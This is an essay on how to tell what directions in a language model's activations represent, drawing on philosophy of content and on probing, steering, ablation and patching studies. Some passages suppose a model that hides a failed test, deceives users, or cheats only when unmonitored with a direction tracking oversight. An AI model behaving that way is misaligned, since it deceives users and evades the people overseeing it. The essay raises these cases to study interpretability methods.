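Testing a probe on new examples also matters, because with thousands of numbers in each activation and only a few hundred examples, the probe can nearly always find some direction that fits by chance. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, recount a proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of possible accidental correlations grows as models get larger. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, many of the similarities earlier work had found between models disappeared. New examples can show that a correlation was accidental, but they can't rule out a real correlation with the wrong property.

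### Told to lie, or deceiving

Suppose that a state inside a model is either on or off, and that it simply copies whether the prompt told the model to lie. Half of the prompts do. The model deceives the user in 90% of these cases and in 10% of the others, so a thousand cases look like this:

| | Deceiving | Not deceiving |
|---|---|---|
| Told to lie (state on) | 450 | 50 |
| Not told to lie (state off) | 50 | 450 |

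Whether the model was told to lie can always be read from the state, so the state carries 1 bit about the instruction. Given the state, the remaining uncertainty about deception is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits, so the state carries 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about deception.

A probe for the instruction will be right every time and a probe for deception 90% of the time, though both read the same state. A researcher who labelled only deception would see 90% accuracy and might well conclude that the model had a slightly noisy representation of deception.

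On the loosest informational account, the state represents both properties. On Dretske's strict definition, it carries only the information that the prompt told the model to lie, because the probability of deception given the state never reaches 1. In *How Informational Teleosemantics Works*, Heemskerk (2024) argues that cognitive neuroscientists implicitly take a state's content to be the item in the environment with which it shares the most mutual information. On this account, too, the state represents the instruction to lie, with which it shares 1 bit, compared with 0.53 bits for deception.

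The researcher has to look at the 100 cases where only one of the two properties is present to discover this. In some, the user has asked for false statements as part of a game, so the model says false things without deceiving anyone. In others, nobody told the model to lie, but it hides a failed test from the user. In all 100, the state tracks whether the model was told to lie, not whether it deceives. On a new test set with 250 cases of each of the four combinations of these properties, the probe for the instruction is still perfect, but the probe for deception is right only half the time, which is no better than guessing.

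The state's information about deception has fallen from 0.53 bits to zero, although nothing in the model has changed. Mutual information depends on how often things occur together in a set of cases, and the researcher chose that set. What a state represents should not depend on which texts a researcher happens to collect, so an informational account must also specify which set of cases counts.

### Horses, and cows at night

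A larger problem is that if a state represents whatever it correlates with, it can never be wrong. In a well-known example, you see a cow at night and take it for a horse. Your "horse" state should count as wrong. But if cows at night also cause this state, then it correlates with horses and cows at night, so it represents "horse or cow at night", which is true of the cow. Every apparent mistake widens the content in the same way. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem because the content becomes a list joined by "or".

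Measuring information by degrees does not explain how a state can be wrong. The horse state carries information about horses, but it carries more about the property of being either a horse or one of the cows that activate it, because that property is present in exactly the cases where the state is on. The state carries no more information about any property than about "whatever activates this state", and if that is what it represents, it is never wrong. This is partly why Heemskerk uses the functions of cognitive systems to narrow down the possible contents before comparing them.

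Informational accounts face a similar difficulty in saying which link in a causal chain a state represents. When you see a dog, light from it reaches your eye and forms a pattern on your retina, and your brain state correlates with the dog, the light and the pattern. With a language model, the chain might run from a supplier's deception to a customer's complaint about it, then to the tokens in the prompt and finally to the activation. The activation correlates better with the tokens than with the deception, but we usually want to know about the deception.

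The "terrified" vector's response to the cheerful user's Tylenol dose is a real example of the disjunction problem. The response could wrongly indicate fear, correctly indicate danger, or correctly indicate fear-or-danger, and all three descriptions fit the correlations equally well.

In the dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a speaker named John applies the problem to interpretability. Suppose a network has a direction for horses that sometimes activates for cows at night. A researcher who looks through the inputs that activate it will find horses and a few cows, and may conclude that the direction is polysemantic, meaning it represents several unrelated things. But the direction might represent only horses, and its activations for cows might be errors.

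Researchers face this choice whenever a direction responds to something unexpected. Suppose a "deception" direction also responds to sarcasm and to an honest but clumsily written invoice. If the researchers look for what these inputs have in common and rename the direction "suspicious wording", they have assumed that none of the direction's responses are errors. If they call every unexpected input a false positive, no evidence could show that their label was wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, also take seriously the possibility that a direction represents something that is useful for prediction but for which people have no concept.

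One reader replied to the dialogue that only the predictions we make from concepts can be right or wrong, not the concepts themselves. If you take the cow for a horse and confidently expect to see a horse when you switch on a flashlight, you are wrong. If you expect brown fur or black-and-white spots with equal probability, your state may simply mean "horse or cow at night".

Researchers could test whether the unexpected activations are mistakes by ablating the "deception" direction only on those inputs, such as the honest email, and measuring how well the model predicts the rest of the text. If the model predicts better without the direction, the activation was probably a mistake, but if it predicts worse, the direction probably represents something broader than its label.

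I think this is a good way to look for errors, but it gives up the idea that correlation determines content, because it depends on the state's later effects. It also assumes that we know what the predictions are about. A model that activates "deception" for the email may then predict an angry reply from the customer. If the customer was just as suspicious and does reply angrily, the model has predicted the text correctly but was still wrong about the supplier.

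### What training selected a direction to indicate

Dretske first tried to solve the problem by looking at how a creature learns. A teacher makes sure that only dogs set off a certain state, and when the training is over, the state represents dogs. If a fox sets it off later, that is an error. Fodor objected that learning has no clear end. He also argued that a fox appearing just before training ended would have set off the state too, so we could equally say that the creature had learned to recognise anything that is either a dog or a fox. The teacher's intention to teach it about dogs can't settle the matter, because intentions already represent things, and representation is what the theory was supposed to explain.

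The first objection is less serious for language models because a training run has a recorded last step. The second still applies, because a direction that responds to the honest email today would also have responded to it just before training ended.

Dretske later answered the second objection by appealing to why the state exists. A heart's function is to pump blood because natural selection preserved hearts for doing so, and a heart that stops still has that function. Similarly, on his view, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and misrepresents when it fails to perform this function. Philosophers call this approach teleosemantics.

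Goldstein and Levinstein point out that gradient descent keeps weights that reduce a language model's prediction errors, much as natural selection keeps traits that help animals survive. Unlike genetic mutations, changes to weights are not random, but Goldstein and Levinstein think this difference does not matter, because both processes set a standard for normal and abnormal functioning. On this view, what the state represents depends on which of its responses improved the predictions, so it does not matter that a fox would have set it off just before training ended. If responding to foxes made the predictions worse, further training would have tended to remove that response.

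However, selection has difficulty determining which property is represented when two properties always occurred together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) discusses bacteria that die in oxygen-rich water and contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull them towards magnetic north, which in their part of the ocean is also down, towards mud with little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. Either the magnets wrongly indicated that there was little oxygen above, or they correctly indicated the local magnetic field. Selection does not easily settle which, because the bacteria found the mud by following the field, so evolution favoured both.

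Frogs snap at small, dark, moving things, which are usually flies, and philosophers disagree about what the frog's visual signal represents. Karen Neander argued that evolution can select a system only for responding to what it can detect. A frog's eyes cannot detect nutritional value, so on her view the signal represents something small, dark and moving. Ruth Millikan, whose theory gives more weight to the systems that use a signal, holds that it represents frog food.

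We can apply their disagreement to the table above, although Neander's theory was meant for perception. Suppose training kept the state because instructions to lie helped the model predict the deception that usually followed. On Neander's view, the state represents the instruction and is correct in all thousand cases, while on Millikan's it represents deception and is wrong in 100 of them. Both views use the same training history, so we could not determine which is right even from a complete record of training.

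A direction might also have no function at all. The thumping noise a heart makes is a by-product, because it did not help our ancestors survive. Gradient descent changes all of a model's weights together, so it can produce by-products too. To show that training selected a direction for the information it carries, researchers would have to track the direction through saved versions of the model, rather than only probe the finished one, and test whether that information improved the model's predictions.

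Landau and Keren bring the philosopher Donald Davidson's "Swampman" thought experiment into the discussion of AI. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact copy of a person. Swampman behaves normally but has no history of evolution or learning, so on the selection view its brain states represent nothing. The philosopher Nicholas Shea, who has developed a more flexible version of teleosemantics, accepts this but adds that Swampman's states would acquire content as it began to learn from feedback.

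The equivalent for a language model is a file of random numbers that happens to match the weights of Claude. Every probe and steering experiment would give the same results on both, but only Claude's directions would represent anything. The file would not acquire content in Shea's way just by answering questions, either, unless somebody used the results to train it. If the selection view is right, no experiment on a finished model can determine by itself what its directions represent.

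*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that teleosemantics does not explain how representation begins, because selection can give a state content only if the rest of the system is already organised to use it. A trained model already has this organisation, so the difficulty mostly concerns early training.

### Text or the world

During pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, gradient descent adjusts a model to give a high probability to the next token in a text. This might mean that the model's states represent only text. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that listens in on a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages well enough to write sensibly about coconuts, though it has never come across one.

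Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that text carries information about the world because people who live in the world write it. The link is indirect, but so is our own link to ancient cities, which we know from books. Iwan Williams (2025) warns in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that the link may be weak, since people often write about things that are absent, false or fictional. Much of what people write about deception, for example, is fiction, so a "deception" direction probably carries much more information about whether a passage describes deception than about whether anyone was really deceived.

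On the selection view, what a direction represents depends on why training kept it. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and that, for a while, hardly anyone hears about it. A model that continued "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw" would be wrong about Poland, but it would correctly predict what people write. It would therefore succeed by the standard of pre-training, which rewards probable text.

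Some states inside the model may still represent the world rather than text, as a step towards predicting what people will write. For example, the model might first represent a country's true capital and then adjust its answer to imitate someone who is bad at geography. It might instead rely directly on which words occur together, which could produce the same answers.

Williams proposes an experiment to distinguish them. People may well mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, and Nigeria with Lagos more often than with Abuja. Researchers could adjust a model's activations to match either the real capitals or the most common word pairs, and see which change improves its performance more. For a model that has only been pre-trained, better performance means assigning higher probability to what people write. Chen and colleagues changed the activations of two such models to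 match a city's real location less closely, and the models became worse at naming its country. Williams objects that Chen and colleagues scored the answers by whether they were true and did not test a rival structure based on word pairs.

Chatbots go through further training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide the first model's training. If people prefer true answers, training favours states that help the model get the facts right. Williams, like Coelho Mollo and Millière, thinks that such states can represent the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest, more tentatively, that pre-training may sometimes be enough, for example in board games. A model trained on legal Othello moves can predict them better by keeping track of the board. But this is an unusually easy case, because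 the board and the rules determine which moves are legal, whereas the facts only partly determine what people write about Poland.

A direction might develop in pre-training because it helps to predict stories about liars, and then survive further training because it helps the model give honest answers. It is then unclear which stage determines the direction's content. Biologists face the same question about penguins' flippers, which evolved from wings but no longer have the function of flight. Because of such cases, some philosophers hold that only recent selection determines a trait's function. If they are right, the last stage of training matters most, as long as it helped to keep the direction. A direction that further training merely left alone would be more like an emu's wings, which remain even though selection no longer maintains them.

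Further training also rewards truth indirectly at best. The people who compare answers can reward only what they believe to be true, and the second model learns to predict their judgements. When they are mistaken, training favours the false answer they believe. Training may therefore have selected a direction that we call "truth" because it indicates what raters will accept. Truth and rater acceptance are hardest to tell apart on the questions that the raters got right.

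### Functions without a history

Two papers from 2026 question whether theories based on selection apply to AI at all. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, argues that teleosemantics gained its credibility from animals without language, which evolution selected for feeding and fleeing, and that it explains much less about systems selected for producing adequate language. A frog that misses the fly goes hungry whatever anyone says, but people decide what counts as a good answer from a chatbot. This objection is strong where training only rewards plausible text, but weaker where training depends on something that people's opinions cannot change, such as whether a program runs.

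*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* proposes that a model's functions depend on what people use it for, rather than on its training history. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its developers only trained it to predict text. Each part of the model then has the function of doing whatever it does to help with that task, even if nobody knows what that is. For example, Roman concrete lasts well in seawater because some of its minerals form plates that resist cracking. The Romans didn't know this, but they wanted concrete that lasted, so forming these plates was the minerals' function.

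This account leaves room for error, since a part that should carry information about something can fail to do so. It also fits the aims of interpretability researchers, who mostly want to know why a model fails at its present tasks. On this account, the same direction can have different contents in different products. That is strange, but perhaps no stranger than a column of mercury measuring temperature in one instrument and pressure in another.

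A more serious problem is that some directions may serve nobody's purpose. Suppose a model cheats only when nobody is monitoring it, and one direction indicates whether anybody is. This direction does not help with any task people deploy the model for, so it would have no function and represent nothing. Yet safety researchers want to interpret exactly this kind of direction. An account based on training history handles this case better. If unmonitored cheating earned higher rewards, training selected the direction because it indicated when nobody was watching.

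### What steering adds

On the simple informational account, a state's content depends on the inputs and events that the state correlates with. Steering changes the state directly and shows what the state causes, so it provides no evidence about content. Suppose a researcher tosses a coin in each of the thousand cases and switches the state on or off accordingly. The model may well lie whenever the state is on, but the state now carries information only about the coin toss, not about the prompt.

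Long before anyone steered a language model, philosophers discussed a similar case, in which electrodes in the brain could set off the state that normally represents dogs. Nobody wants to conclude that the state represents electrodes, but Fodor's solution to the disjunction problem has trouble with such cases. He proposed that a state represents dogs if foxes set it off only because dogs do, while dogs would still set it off if foxes did not. But electrodes would set it off whether or not dogs did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that hardly any brain state would then meet Fodor's condition. Hardly any direction in a language model would meet it either, since a researcher can add any of them by hand.

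The selection view handles steering more easily. If training selected a direction for indicating deception, then adding it while the model reads an honest email makes the model misrepresent the email as deceptive, just as the bar magnet misleads the bacteria. But we can describe the experiment this way only if we already know what the direction represents.

Steering and ablation provide some indirect evidence about selection. During training, gradient descent calculates how a small change in each activation would affect the model's errors. If changes along a direction have no effect on the output, this calculation provides no signal to strengthen that direction, however much information it carries. Such a direction is probably a by-product, unless it had effects earlier in training.

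The best test of this is to ablate the direction at its normal strength, on text like the training data, and see whether the model's predictions get worse. If they do, the direction was useful, but the test doesn't show which property made it useful. For example, ablating the state in the table would make the model worse at predicting its lies whether the state represented deception or only the instruction to lie.

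## Use-based accounts of what a direction represents

On use-based accounts, a state represents X only if the rest of the system uses it as a stand-in for X, responding to the state because it cannot respond to X directly. A tree's rings carry information about its age, but nothing in the tree uses that information, so on these accounts the rings do not represent the tree's age.

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, explains Ruth Millikan's version of this idea with honeybees. A bee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances. The direction of the dance correlates with the direction of the nectar, and the time spent waggling with its distance. Other bees, the consumers of the signal, watch the dance and fly off accordingly. On Millikan's theory, the consumers' behaviour determines what the dance represents. It represents the condition that made this behaviour successful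 while natural selection was shaping it. Two seconds of waggling might represent nectar 400 metres away. If there is no nectar there, the dance misrepresents, whatever made the bee perform it. The theory therefore has an answer to the disjunction problem, because the content does not include every possible cause of the dance.

In a language model, we can treat the layers before an activation as the producer and the layers after it as the consumer. Shea doubts that this division works for brains, where connections run forwards, backwards and sideways. Consumers in the brain also often produce only another internal state, and it is hard to say when such a state is successful without already knowing what it represents. Producers and consumers are easier to separate in a transformer, but every later layer reads from and adds to the same residual stream, so a single direction can have dozens of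 consumers. The simplest solution is to count all the later layers as one consumer and the model's output as its behaviour.

Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, applies Millikan's theory to an algorithm that gives each word a vector, and argues that these vectors describe facts about the contexts in which words appear. On this view, the vector for "lie" describes how people use the word, not what lying is. Mallory also classes the vectors as what Millikan called "pushmi-pullyu" representations, which both describe a situation and direct a response to it, as the bees' dance does. If some directions in language models are also of this kind, it would be no surprise that the same vector can be used both to detect a property and to produce it.

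Shea's own theory does not rely on consumers. It starts from a "task function", which Harding summarises in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* as a robust behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised. A state represents a property if it correlates with that property and the correlation helps to explain how the system performs the task. This theory suits language models better because researchers can choose a task and measure performance on it without first dividing the model into producers and consumers.

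### Removing information and correcting it

Harding turns these ideas into experiments. A pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three criteria:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: an activation can, at least in principle, represent the property wrongly.

A task here is a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. Probes test the first criterion. Harding defines two interventions on activations, "ablate" and "correct", to test the other two.

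An ablation reduces the information about one property and leaves information about other properties unchanged. If the model uses the ablated information, its performance should get worse in the way we would expect from losing it. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. Without information about whether the subject is singular or plural, it should choose each about half the time. If it instead chooses "was" 99% of the time and "were" 1%, its performance has also dropped, but the intervention has disturbed tense, not number. Performance should stay the same on inputs where number is irrelevant.

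This is stricter than ablation as earlier sections defined it. In the first toy example, where the cut-off was 3.7, setting the projection to zero would make the classifier label every passage "honest", which replaces the information instead of removing it. Removing it would require setting the projection close to 3.7, where the classifier favors neither answer.

Nobody can directly observe how the later layers extract information from an activation, so Harding uses probes as substitutes for those layers. The Ablate operation must make the output of every plausible, successful probe for the property less certain, while leaving the outputs of probes for other properties about the same. Researchers can only approximate this requirement, by training several probes for the property and choosing a finite list of other properties to check.

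The Correct intervention applies to cases where the model fails. It changes the activation so that probes read the true value from it, again leaving other properties alone, and the model's performance should then improve. Harding's example is BERT, an older language model, judging the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. One explanation is that BERT represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the activation so that probes classify the word as a noun should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence. If the change makes no difference, the mistake must have some other cause, even if a probe originally classified the word as a verb. Harding proposes this experiment but does not run it.

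### Must a representation be able to be wrong?

*Representation in large language models*, by the philosopher Cameron Yetman, keeps the Information criterion but divides use into three conditions. The system must be able to exploit the information (Exploitability). Exploiting it must enable behaviour that relates to the represented feature and survives small changes in circumstances (Behavior). The state must also play a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour (Role). A map of Toronto meets these conditions when someone navigates with it, but not if they can only use it to soak up spilled milk. Yetman claims that Information and these three conditions are together sufficient for representation, but leaves open whether all four are necessary.

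Unlike Harding, Yetman does not tie representation to a particular task. A map of Toronto helps explain how its owner gets between any two points in the city, not only from the railway station to one shopping centre. This generality is a useful requirement for a "deception direction". If ablating the direction affects only one benchmark, the direction may meet Harding's criteria for that benchmark, but we have little reason to think that the model represents deception in general.

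Yetman also drops the misrepresentation criterion, because accuracy alone explains neither success nor failure. Someone who holds an accurate map upside down will reliably get lost, and someone who only drives on highways will do well with a map that is wrong about every other street. These examples show that success also depends on how the system uses a representation, but they do not show that something could be a representation without being able to be wrong. Harding's criterion requires only that errors be possible, and the map in the second example does misrepresent the other streets.

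Yetman's other objection is that knowledge represents the world but cannot be false. However, the state of a person who knows that it is Tuesday would have been false on Wednesday, although we would not then have called it knowledge. The criterion is worth keeping for language models because safety researchers want to know whether an unexpected response from a "deception direction" is a mistake or a sign that the label is wrong.

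A more serious difficulty is that the evidence Yetman accepts does not establish that a direction meets the conditions. For Exploitability, Yetman argues that if a small linear probe can extract some information, a much larger network can too. But this concerns what a network could learn to do. A trained model has fixed weights, and they may multiply the number that carries the information by zero. Yetman tests for Behavior and Role by changing the activation, for instance by adding a vector, and checking whether the related behaviour changes. A direction can pass this test without meeting those two conditions.

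### A direction that steers but is never used

Steering shows that the later layers respond to a direction. It does not show that they use the information that the direction normally carries.

Suppose a model's activations consist of two numbers, (a, b). The first is +1 when the text is deceptive and −1 when it is honest. The second is 0 on all normal inputs. The later layers compute 3b, which is the log-odds that the model will warn the reader about the text. On normal inputs the log-odds are 0, so the model warns the reader half the time, whether or not the text is deceptive.

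The vector (1, 1) detects deception perfectly, because its dot product with an activation is a + b, which is +1 for every deceptive text and −1 for every honest one. Adding the vector also steers the model. It produces the activation (a + 1, 1), which has log-odds of 3, so the chance of a warning rises from 50% to 95%. This rise is due entirely to the change in b, because the model never uses a, the only number that carries any information about deception. A researcher who saw only that the vector detects deception and steers warnings could easily and mistakenly conclude that the model uses a representation of deception along (1, 1) to decide when to warn people.

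Ablation also misleads. Projecting (1, 1) out of (a, 0) leaves (a/2, −a/2), and the output becomes −1.5a. Before the ablation, the chance of a warning was 50% on both deceptive and honest texts. It falls to 18% on deceptive texts, as we would expect if the warnings had depended on a representation of deception, and rises to 82% on honest ones. The ablation itself made the warnings depend on whether a text is deceptive.

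Harding's stricter test gets this case right. A probe with weights (1, −1) also detects deception perfectly on normal inputs, and after the projection it still gives a/2 + a/2 = a. The information is still there, so the projection does not count as an ablation. Setting a to zero does count, because every activation becomes (0, 0) and no probe can tell the texts apart. The output stays at zero, which indicates that the model was not using the information.

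The difference-in-means vector for this example is (2, 0), and adding it doesn't change the output. Researchers would therefore find (1, 1) only with a method that looks for steering effects. A difference-in-means vector can also mislead when it does change the output. Suppose instead that the later layers compute 3 × max(0, a − 2), so the output depends on a only when a is above 2, which never happens on normal text. Adding (2, 0) twice to an honest activation raises a from −1 to 3 and the output from 0 to 3. Steering and reading then involve the same number, but the later layers don't use that number on any normal text.

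This explanation could apply to the Golden Gate Bridge experiment, which set the feature to an extreme value. To determine whether it applies to the emotion vectors in Claude, we need to know how much the projection onto each vector varies on ordinary text, and whether steering changed it by more than that. Knowing the length of the added vector relative to an average activation is not enough.

### The subspace illusion

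*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) studies this problem for activation patching. In this method, researchers run a model on one input but replace an activation, or only its projection onto some direction, with the value from a run on another input. Patching seems safer than steering because the new value comes from a real input.

Their toy network turns an input x into three numbers, (x, 0, x). The output is the third number plus twice the second, so the network returns x. Only the third number contributes to the output, because the second is always zero and the first has no effect. Suppose we patch along the direction (1, 1, 0), using the projection from another input, x′. The three numbers become (x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2 and x, and the output is x + (x′ − x) = x′. Patching the third number would have given the same output. The patch along (1, 1, 0)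 therefore produces the right answer through a pathway that the network never uses on real inputs.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. They gave the model a sentence in which Mary and John visit a shop, ending with "John gave a bottle of milk to". The correct next word is "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention in layers 7 and 8 passes on whether the repeated name came first or second, and that attention in layers 9 to 11 uses this information to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 comes between these two steps but contributes little.

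They used distributed alignment search to find directions for the position of the names. This method trains a direction so that patching along it changes the model's answer as intended. They applied it to the MLP's internal activations and to the residual stream. The table gives the average share of the model's preference for the correct name, measured in log-odds, that each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average, which was the aim.

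| Patch | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| Trained direction only | 47% | 141% |
| Trained direction, minus the part that the next weights ignore | 14% | 128% |

Patching the MLP's whole activation slightly strengthened the model's preference for the correct answer, but patching one direction within it removed almost half of that preference. Most of this effect came from combining two parts of the direction, as with (1, 1). One part differed between the inputs but did not affect the output, and the other could affect the output but hardly differed between the inputs. Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion, and they found such directions even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

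Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who included the developers of distributed alignment search, objected to this name in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They showed that removing the part of a direction that the next weights ignore is a poor test, because it can reject good directions as illusions. In the toy network, patching the third number from 1 to 5 changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. But changing the three numbers by (0, −1, 2) has no effect on the output, so the direction for the third number also has a part that the weights ignore. If we remove that part and patch again, the output is only 1.8, so the test would reject the one direction that the network uses to compute its output.

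Wu and colleagues also thought that the search had failed in the MLP, since patching along the trained direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 70% for their own search in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this point, arguing that several parts of a model often contribute to the same answer, so a part that shifts the log-odds halfway matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

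The deeper disagreement is about whether a direction like this is an illusion or reveals something about the network. In the (a, b) example, the output 3b equals 1.5(a + b) − 1.5(a − b). We could say that the model has two readings of deception, a + b and a − b, which always cancel out, and that ablating (1, 1) removes one and reveals the effect of the other. The arithmetic is consistent both with this description and with the one that treats the direction as an illusion.

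Makelov and colleagues discuss this possibility for GPT-2 and think it unlikely that strong effects would often cancel so exactly. A use-based account gives a more direct reason to reject it. However we describe the calculation, the model's warnings don't depend on whether the text is deceptive. Its success at the task doesn't depend on this information either, so saying that it represents deception would explain nothing about its warnings. By this standard, Makelov and colleagues were right to be suspicious of the MLP direction, although one of their tests was faulty, as Wu and colleagues pointed out.

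*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) later examined how common the problem is and found that patching with difference-in-means vectors, rebuilding activations with an SAE and distributed alignment search all produced activations unlike those from normal inputs. The paper illustrates how this happens with a class of activations that fill a circle of radius r. The points (r, 0) and (0, r), measured from the centre, are both on the circle's edge. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), which is outside the circle, about 1.4r from the centre, even though each coordinate is normal on its own.

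Grant and colleagues argue that an unusual activation produced by an intervention is harmless if the later layers treat it as they would a normal one, but a problem if it activates a hidden pathway or changes behaviour that the experiment does not measure. In a model with seven billion parameters, they also trained distributed alignment search to stay closer to normal activations without reducing its accuracy.

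*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) planted hidden pathways in models to test this danger. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, so the models behaved as before, and the researchers knew exactly which interventions relied on them. When distributed alignment search was trained on a gender task in these models, between 81% and 100% of its successes worked mainly through the planted pathways. A search for effective directions will therefore readily use a hidden pathway if one exists.

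Results were much more reassuring in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, where at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on individual units being active outside their normal range. This suggests that the simplest version of the illusion is rare, at least in these models. But checking units one at a time could miss cases like the circle, where individually normal numbers form an abnormal combination.

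### Testing for use

To test whether a model uses some information, researchers should keep the whole activation within its normal range, not just its projection onto one direction. In the (a, b) example, suppose we change an honest text's projection onto (1, 1) to the usual value for a deceptive text. The activation changes from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The new projection is normal, but b is now outside its normal range, and the output jumps from 0 to 3.

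Swapping whole activations between real inputs avoids this. In the example, the swap changes (−1, 0) to (1, 0) and leaves the output at zero. We can also judge a single direction by comparing its effect with that of swapping the whole activation. In GPT-2's residual stream, patching the trained direction had about the same effect as patching the whole activation, as we would expect if the direction carried the information the model uses. In the MLP, patching one direction seemed to have a much larger effect than patching the whole activation that contained it, which is a good reason to be suspicious of that direction.

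The two inputs should differ only in the property of interest, because a swap also transfers everything else that differs between them. Such pairs are easy to construct for the order of two names but harder for deception. One could use the same email from a supplier twice and change only an earlier sentence, so that the supplier either knows or doesn't know that the parts are faulty. Harding also points out that a swap relies on the model representing the second input correctly, so it cannot by itself show what would have happened if the model had represented the first input correctly.

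The Tylenol prompts, which differ only in the dose, would suit a test of this kind. Researchers could take the projection onto the "afraid" vector from the prompt with a dangerous dose, insert it into the prompt with a safe dose, and see whether the model's advice becomes more urgent. They could then do the reverse, and compare both results with those from swapping the whole activation. If swapping the projection had little effect at these natural values, that would suggest Claude does not rely much on the vector when it gives medical advice, even if strong steering changes the advice greatly.

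Removing information from a model may not change its behaviour even if the model was using that information, because the model may have two mechanisms that are each sufficient for the behaviour. Yetman compares this to a house that catches fire from burning grease and from lightning at the same time, where preventing only one of the fires would not save the house. Researchers can look for a second mechanism by ablating the two separately and then together.

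A model's use of a representation can also change during a task. Yetman reports that late in a game, the Othello model often computes its next move before it computes the state of the board, probably because almost every empty square is a legal move by then. Ablating its representation of the board might make little difference at that stage, even though the model depends on it earlier in the game.

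Repairing real errors can provide the strongest evidence if the repairs do not all change the output in the same way. Any vector that makes BERT output "grammatical" more often would fix its mistake about the waltzes. Suppose that BERT also wrongly accepts "She furniture the room" because it represents "furniture" as a verb. Correcting both words to nouns should make BERT accept the sentence about waltzes and reject the one about furniture, which a vector that simply favours one answer could not do.

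The same test would work for a deception direction. Researchers could lower its activation on the honest but clumsy email, raise it on a real deception that it fails to respond to, and check whether the model predicts the rest of each text better. If predictions improved in both cases, that would be good evidence that the model uses the direction to track deception and that the unexpected responses were errors.

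A finding that a direction represents something would still concern only a part of the model. Harding and Yetman both try to explain how internal states contribute to behaviour, and neither claims that a state that meets their conditions is a belief or an intention.

Some properties may also be too closely related for any of these tests to separate. Researchers could be certain that a model uses a state and still not know whether to call it fear or danger. Harding accepts that when two properties are correlated in the training data and no intervention can change one without the other, there may be no fact about which one the activations represent.

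## Conceptual-role accounts of what a direction represents

On conceptual-role accounts, a state is the concept of red because of its links to other concepts. A person who has the concept of red also knows that red things are coloured and that what is red is not blue. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* uses a thermostat to explain why responding to something is not enough for having a concept of it. A thermostat responds to the temperature of a room, and the heating system uses its response, but hardly anyone would say that the thermostat has the concept of warmth. To find out whether a direction represents deception, we would therefore examine which inferences the model makes from it.

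### Inferential links and free combination

On a conceptual-role account, having the concept of a vixen means being ready to conclude that a female fox is a vixen and that a vixen is a mammal. The second inference doesn't work in reverse, since most mammals are not vixens. Logical words are the clearest case. *Inferentialism, Australian-Style* explains that a mental symbol means "and" if accepting P and Q separately leads to accepting "P and Q", and vice versa.

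Wilfrid Sellars put inference at the centre of the theory of meaning in the 1950s, and Gilbert Harman, Ned Block and Robert Brandom later developed the idea in different ways. In *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, Block (1997) includes in a thought's conceptual role the effects it would have as well as those it does have. This makes interventions relevant, because adding a direction shows what the model would do if that direction were active. Harman's version, quoted in *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*, also includes links to things in the world, such as between seeing a fox and thinking of one. Brandom defines conceptual role by the inferences a thinker ought to make.

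Whether a model can be wrong depends partly on whether its concepts consist of the inferences it tends to make or the inferences it ought to make. Suppose a model regularly concludes that a speaker was deceptive just because a statement was false. On the first view, the model has a different concept from ours, one that covers honest mistakes, while on the second it may have our concept and reason badly with it. The second view needs a source for the standard of correct inference, and the obvious candidates are the people whose language the model has learned and the training that rewarded some answers over others.

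Concepts must also combine with one another. Under Gareth Evans's generality constraint, from *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), anyone who can think that John is happy must also have the conceptual resources to think that Harry is happy, and that John is sad, or tall, or anything else they have a conception of. *The generality of particular thought* argues for a weaker requirement. According to Shea (2024), in *Concepts at the Interface*, combination matters because a concept is a part that we can move from thought to thought, and it also gives us access to stored information. This is why we can picture a crab on skis, which we have never seen, and guess that it is going downhill.

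A "deception" direction should therefore work with any deceiver and any victim. "The supplier deceived the customer" and "The customer deceived the supplier" might well have the same projection onto it. The projection is a single number and cannot show who deceived whom, so the rest of the activation has to encode that. Researchers could test whether it does by adding the direction while the model processes the supplier's statement, and checking whether the model then predicts that the customer will believe something false. Adding it at the customer's statement should instead make the model predict that the supplier will be misled. A vector that only made words such as "fraud" more likely would not produce this difference.

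### Conceptual roles in a model trained on text

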